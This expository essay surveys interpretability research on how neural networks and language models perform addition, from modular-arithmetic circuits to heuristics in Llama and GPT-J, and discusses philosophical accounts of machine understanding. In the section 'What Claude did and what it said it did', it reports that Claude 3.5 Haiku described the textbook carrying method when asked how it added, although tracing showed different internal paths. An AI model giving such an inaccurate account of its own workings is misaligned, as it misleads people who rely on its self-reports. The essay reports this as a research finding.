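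On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 240°, halfway between their angles of 270° and 210°. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, at 60°. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The area around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

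The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The network compensated by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three.

The two methods therefore predict different scores for a possible answer $c$:

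$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Pizza's extra factor makes the network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The ordinary transformer's scores depended much less on the distance between $a$ and $b$.

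Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet the researchers' strict threshold. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm or several?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. It describes both as approximations of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the network picks out a set of likely answers,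 and only the right answer is in all the sets.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and measurements on both kinds of transformer and on simpler networks matched this prediction. McCracken and colleagues compare the variation between networks to the variation between programs that implement the same search algorithm but may store their data differently.

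Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, arguing that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one supposedly a Clock and the other a Pizza. In both, the inputs to the MLP units for a given frequency formed a flat disc, as expected for the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the Clock's circle cannot appear in these inputs if the units follow a simple wave formula and treat the two numbers symmetrically, as they nearly always did across hundreds of trained networks.

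But the distributions for the two kinds of network differed significantly in every comparison that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reported. The difference was large on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which checks whether the output responds the same way to a small change in either number. Some units in the ordinary transformer also responded to the sum of the angles, as the Clock predicts.

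Whether these networks share one algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and any program that runs Adam must specify further details. "Put the numbers on circles and combine several frequencies" is a good description of all these networks, and it explains why they handle new sums. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong also requires knowing how much its confidence depends on the distance between the numbers.

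A network can also look disorganised because researchers have analysed it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain if the numbers are reordered as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7, the same as $2 \times 6 = 12$. The networks turn multiplication into addition in this way and then add the exponents as on a clock.

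### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or memorized sums. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. For each operation, about 200 MLP units in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's units, were enough to account for most of the performance.

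Many of these units activated in a recognisable pattern. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range, which helped with 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded to even numbers or numbers in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one such heuristic. It counted a match when the problems that most strongly activated a unit overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover.

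Ablation supported the idea that the heuristics work together. When the researchers removed all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Accuracy did not fall to zero because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In a separate test on Pythia 6.9B, the researchers removed 25 units per layer, chosen only from the heuristics that should apply to each problem. Accuracy dropped almost to zero, far more than when they removed random heuristic units.

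The same test gave similar results throughout the part of Pythia's training they examined, which began when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, they saw no sign of one mechanism replacing another.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found something more orderly in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. In these models, the vector for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 is close to

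$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^\top,$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry grows with the number and the others go around in circles, so together they form a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is even.

They patched vectors computed from this formula into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to test whether it uses the helix. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching the full activations. Patching the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable quantities does not by itself explain the result.

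Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around these circles. For 27 + 64, the angles on the circle with period 100 are 97.2° and 230.4°, which add up to 327.6°, the position of 91. This method needs no separate carry, which might help explain why researchers have struggled to find one. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, some MLPs build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. As with the small networks, the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs combine the angles. Patching in the helix for the sum worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and the researchers suggest that adding angles may be only one of several methods a model uses.

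The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that reads the circle with period 2 would look like a heuristic for even numbers, and one that reads the circle with the longest period would look like a heuristic for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with values predicted from the helix and retained about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such periodic features are only part of the mechanism. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

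### What Claude did and what it said it did

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other computed the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. The model had probably learned this explanation from texts that teach addition, but learned to add by predicting answers, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it adds. The evidence for the two paths is also limited, because the researchers traced them in a second network that only approximates the original. However, they checked the account with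 interventions on the model itself.

The last-digit path was more than a memory of particular sums, since the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic problems. In one citation, for example, the model had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also reuses ordinary base-10 addition for concepts that repeat in a cycle. If it treats months this way, it would find the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around a circle of 12.

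### Does a mixture compute addition?

Heuristics that are each incomplete can combine into an exact method. Suppose one path in a network estimates 27 + 64 to within 4, placing the answer between 87 and 95, and another computes the last digit, 1. The only number in that range ending in 1 is 91. If the estimate is always this close and the last digit is always right, the two paths will correctly add every pair of two-digit numbers. Unlike a lookup table, they reuse the same parts for many sums. It seems fair to say that such a network computes two-digit addition, just as a network that builds a correct Othello board from local rules can have a world model.

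It would be less reasonable to say that the network computes addition in general. For five-digit numbers, whose sums can approach 200,000, it would need either an estimate still accurate to within 4 or further paths for the middle digits. Carrying works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for each column. Testing the model on longer sums might therefore distinguish the two procedures, provided its tokenization allows a fair comparison.

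A network can make occasional mistakes even if it has learned a general rule, just as a person who knows how to add by carrying sometimes slips. It matters whether the mistakes come from noise in a procedure that covers every case or from cases that the procedure does not cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics, but those heuristics gave the right answer less support in total. Some units also failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern, so the heuristics have gaps.

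A model with 98% accuracy could be using a noisy general method, a collection of narrower methods that fails on certain inputs, or a mixture of the two. Anyone claiming that a model computes addition should specify the range of numbers and give evidence that the same parts of the model work across that range. Compact proofs are one way to check this in small networks.

### The same picture from disordered parts

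Networks with almost identical outputs can also differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw an image by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they found most interesting and a program randomly changed the networks behind them. The researchers trained others with ordinary gradient-based methods to reproduce the same images.

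Because the only inputs are coordinates, each unit's activations also form a picture. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, many of these pictures were symmetrical and showed recognisable parts. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, the pictures were irregular, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network splits up related information, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and mixes unrelated information together.

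They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising, learning new things and being creative. If they are right, a model could do well on every available test without the structure that would help it with unfamiliar cases.

The experiment is good evidence that networks with the same outputs can be organised differently inside, but it is weaker evidence about large models. A network trained to reproduce one skull has no examples of a skull with an open mouth, so a separate part that controls the mouth would not help it. Language models learn from huge numbers of varied examples, so their training should favour parts they can reuse. The same kind of training led Nanda and colleagues' network to an orderly rule for addition, with weight decay removing the memorised answers. Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that their findings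 extend to large models.

The two groups of networks also differed in more than their training method. The Picbreeder networks developed through a long series of different images that people had chosen, while the trained networks were optimized to produce one finished image from the start. Individual units or weights may also look disordered even when another description of the network would reveal order, as happened with modular multiplication. A closer test would be to train networks with gradient-based methods on many related skulls, with open and closed mouths, and then check whether any weight or direction controls the mouth without changing the rest of the face.

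## Whether passing the tests amounts to understanding

If researchers find the carry in the adding network, show that the network uses it, and confirm that the network follows the carrying algorithm, they know a great deal about how it adds. Whether it understands addition also depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue in detail that findings like these can support a claim of understanding. Their argument has roughly four steps:

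1. To understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected.
2. An internal structure that does the work of such a grasp is enough for a form of understanding.
3. Experiments have found structures in networks that connect different appearances of one thing, connect things with facts about them, and connect many facts through a single rule.
4. Networks can therefore have conceptual understanding, state-of-the-world understanding and principled understanding.

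They defend the first premise at length, but the second is mostly implicit in their description of features as functionally analogous to human concepts.

Features provide conceptual understanding. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found a feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in a smiley, and lines of code that draw eyes. The feature connects inputs that have little in common except their subject.

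State-of-the-world understanding consists of links that could have been different, such as the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. In a simplified picture, an MLP combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature. If that feature is active enough, the MLP's weights convert it into an output that points partly along the direction for "in San Francisco". The Othello network also updates its links as the game changes. In the version trained on championship games, squares far from the predicted move influenced the prediction, which Beckmann and Queloz interpret as sensitivity to the whole board. This is weak evidence of a coherent grasp, because the same network failed Vafa and colleagues' compression test.

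Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the small network that adds modulo 113 by adding angles. One circuit produces every answer, so it unifies facts that the network first memorised separately. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, also follows a general procedure, but they don't count it because it connects no facts.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection about climate simulations. A scientist with the right classifier could find jet streams in a simulation that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. They reply that linear probes can read the Othello board from the network's activations, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing the encoded board changes the network's moves. The edits are good evidence that the network uses its encoding of the board,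 but they don't answer the objection, because moving a jet stream in the simulation would also change its weather. The objection is to the second premise, and anyone who accepts that premise has to explain why encoding the board amounts to grasping it when encoding a jet stream does not. One possible answer is that training shaped the encoding of the board to help with a task, while nobody selected the simulation's jet streams for anything.

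### What the mixture means for trust

Beckmann and Queloz caution that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general rules, which run in parallel with little central control. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model largely lost its ability to recite training text and answer questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in the prompt.

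A model can also contain a good mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. Models readily accept that all apples are fruits when this follows from two sensible premises, but they are less likely to accept that some apples are institutions when this follows just as validly from two absurd ones. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model is using a general rule or many shortcuts. Finding the rule inside the model doesn't justify full trust either, since something else may override it.

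Queloz and Beckmann's sequel, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), describes what would justify trust. It calls a set of features, links and circuits "sound" for a given task and range of cases if its states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task and its steps use this match to produce correct answers. On this account, a model understands to the extent that it reliably uses sound circuitry, where it applies, to control its output.

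How far a model should be trusted depends on its circuitry. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Researchers traced this suggestion partly to a feature for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When they suppressed the feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think this supports trust only in similar diagnoses. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B reuses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for months, weekdays and hours, which supports trust over a much wider range, as long as those units continue to control the answer.

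### Whether to drop the word

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would replace the question of whether networks understand with their testable question about world models. They have seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that people would still have to ask the question in other words. If a model suggests a surprising diagnosis, a doctor has to decide whether to trust it. The model's benchmark score is little help with an unusual case. Its record on similar cases doesn't help either, because the doctor would have to know the disease to tell which cases are similar. A complete mathematical description of the network would apply equally to good and bad answers. The doctor therefore has to ask whether the model responds to causes or coincidences, whether its answers about symptoms and treatment fit together, and whether it would cope with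 a variation of the case. Philosophers have proposed that understanding consists in one or another of these properties.

This is a convincing argument that people need to ask such questions, but a weaker one for using a single word for them all. If a person can explain a disease, we can usually infer that they can recognise it too. Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn that this inference is unsafe for language models, in which separate mechanisms may support the two abilities. A doctor who hears that a model "understands" preeclampsia is likely to make the inference anyway. Naming the property that researchers tested avoids this risk, although the doctor then has to work out what the results mean together.

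### Why a world model may not be enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, accept that networks may have world models, meaning internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. But they deny that having a world model amounts to human-level understanding. They consider it the wrong standard for understanding, but don't claim that AI models cannot understand.

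The first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and chains of falling dominoes test whether any smaller number other than 1 divides 641. If one does, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. That stretch stays up. Someone who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that no neighbouring domino hit it. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains.

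Proofs provide the second example. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers with

$$x^2 + 4yz = p.$$

For $p = 13$ there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so their number must be odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ also pairs up triples, and because the total is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. That triple has $y = z$, so $p = x^2 + (2y)^2$. For $p = 13$ the unchanged triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives $13 = 3^2 + 2^2$.

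A reader can check all of this without seeing why anyone would choose those triples or look for two ways of pairing them. By the standards Gupta and Pruthi use, someone who understands the proof can pick out the key step, explain why it is natural to try, and outline the strategy.

The third example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper, who held that someone who can picture the jumps but does not know what problem they solve has not understood the theory.

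One reply is that a world model could include abstract states such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any state they like, no failure could count against the world-model account, and the added states would provide all of the explanation. This is a fair criticism of a loose definition, but a weaker one of a specific claim. Researchers could probe a network for an encoding of whether the input is prime, change that encoding and see whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change. Knowing why a proof takes a certain route is much harder to define as a state that a probe could detect.

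The examples also show a limit of principled understanding as Beckmann and Queloz describe it. The circuit for modular addition applies a rule that covers every case, but nothing suggests that the network represents why adding angles works. Many people similarly carry digits when they add without showing that they know why it works. This counts against the network or the person only if we are asking whether they grasp why the method is correct, not just whether they can add.

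### Meaning and form

Another objection would stand even if every experiment succeeded. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. The person receives messages in Chinese and follows the instructions to produce suitable replies. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person does not. Searle's argument relies on the claims that computers, like this person, handle symbols only by their form, and that doing so is not enough for meaning.

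Evidence about a network's internals cannot refute the second claim. If researchers found a detailed world model in a language model, Searle could add the instructions for building it to the book, and the person would still not understand Chinese. The evidence can show that a model does more than look up replies, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on the book being a lookup table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* notes the common reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Measuring activations won't settle whether this reply is right, because both sides can agree on everything that happens in the room.

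Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and what people use them to communicate. The Othello network learned from lists of moves, yet its activations encoded the board. This is evidence against an assumption people often attach to Bender and Koller's argument, that a network trained on sequences of symbols learns only which symbols tend to follow which. But it does not show that the network's states are about Othello discs. A game with the same rules, played with red and green hats, would produce the same lists of moves and the same network, and nobody could tell from the activations which game the lists described.

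Evidence about a network's history might help settle whether it understands. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes the view that a language model can refer to strawberries because people wrote its training texts, and some of those people had encountered strawberries. Critics reply that a proper connection to strawberries requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. Developers also train many models on images and human feedback, so the premise that a model learns only from text is false for them. Researchers can find out what a model was trained on from its training records, without looking inside the model.

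### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, avoids much of this dispute by arguing for the more modest claim that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its internal causal processes are organised as the rule describes, even though it does not store the rule as a statement. This is weaker than explicit knowledge, where the system stores the rule and consults it, but stronger than mere conformity, where its behaviour happens to fit the rule.

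The main condition for understanding is that when inputs share a pattern of meaning, the system's responses to them share an internal cause. In a network that adds by carrying, for example, the same mechanism handles every sum that needs a carry. A lookup table fails this condition because it stores each answer separately.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. He also required that a system recognise inputs with a shared meaning by the same internal property, but the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this condition and requires only that the activations be similar.

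Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed the weights of one MLP so that a language model would output that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The change usually carried over to rephrased questions about the tower and usually left unrelated facts alone, as expected if a single mechanism had produced all the answers about its location. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well. A successful edit may therefore add a new cause of the answer without revealing the old one. Removing the original association and checking which answers fail would be a more direct test.

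Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. The concept is still useful for interpretability research because it distinguishes a rule from a list of cases without requiring the network to be able to state the rule or grasp why it works.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

We usually test people's understanding with a few questions. This works because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define the form incorrectly and write incorrect haikus. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether such tests are also valid for language models.

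Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that gives 1 to every correct use and 0 to every incorrect one, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which every $f \in \mathcal{F}_h$ satisfies

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A person who answers all these questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, $f^*$. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

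The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misjudged roughly 28% of the examples they were shown, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

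In another test, models produced an example and later judged whether it was correct. The scale for inconsistency ran from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1 (guessing). GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherent concepts. That explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, whose misunderstandings seem to have been more consistent.

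The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have different rates. The researchers gave examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but did not measure how often people make them. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it in a stranger's account of an argument. Still, the framework gives a clear reason not to assume that an exam designed for people measures the same thing in a model.

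It also affects how researchers should test internal features. A feature for haikus might pass every test when a model defines the form but play no part when the model writes one. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about a passage but not the language in which Claude continued it. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers therefore have to test it on the tasks where people expect the model to use it.

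### A network that fails just outside its range

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as understanding and what is only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up recorded distances and is right 83% of the time. The other uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal properties, so the second system understands falling objects better. On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do the task, so the first system understands them better, but only for times in its table. Experiments on a network's internals can establish understanding directly only on a model-based account, whereas on an ability-based account they help predict what the network will be able to do.

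Suppose a network learned to add using only two-digit numbers, and it passes every internal test on all 8,100 sums. When it is then given 127 + 64, it answers 91 instead of 191.

This changes nothing for Searle, who holds that even a network that never made a mistake would only be handling symbols. Gupta and Pruthi could say that the network has a method but doesn't know why it works, since someone who knows why ten ones make a ten should also see why the 1 in 127 matters. But a correct answer would not have satisfied them either, because a network can apply a method to longer numbers without representing why the method works.

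By Queloz and Beckmann's standard, the network has sound circuitry for two-digit sums despite the mistake. It could similarly be described as having a local world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, meaning one that holds for only some states of the world. Under Budding's conditions, the network would also have tacit knowledge of carrying in two-digit sums.

Mancoridis and colleagues judge a test of understanding by whether people who pass it can also solve other problems of the same kind. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly but ignores the third digit when adding 127 and 64. If everyone who can add two-digit numbers with a carry can also add 127 and 64, then two-digit sums are a valid test for people, and the network has potemkin understanding of addition. If some children who have just learned to carry make the same mistake as the network, then passing the two-digit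 test does not show that anyone understands addition in general.

Researchers could learn more by finding out why the network failed. The answer 91 suggests that it still carried, because 2 and 6 make only 8 without the carry. To check, they could patch the carry during the run on 127 + 64 and see whether the tens digit changes. They could then look for an attention head that brings the 1 in 127 to the position where the network produces its answer. If the carry still controls the tens digit but no head brings the 1, the procedure works but lacks an input. If the carry no longer controls the tens digit, the procedure has broken down outside the training range. On a model-based account, the network could still be said to understand two-digit addition in either case. Saying simply that it understands addition would be misleading, because people would then expect it to answer 191.
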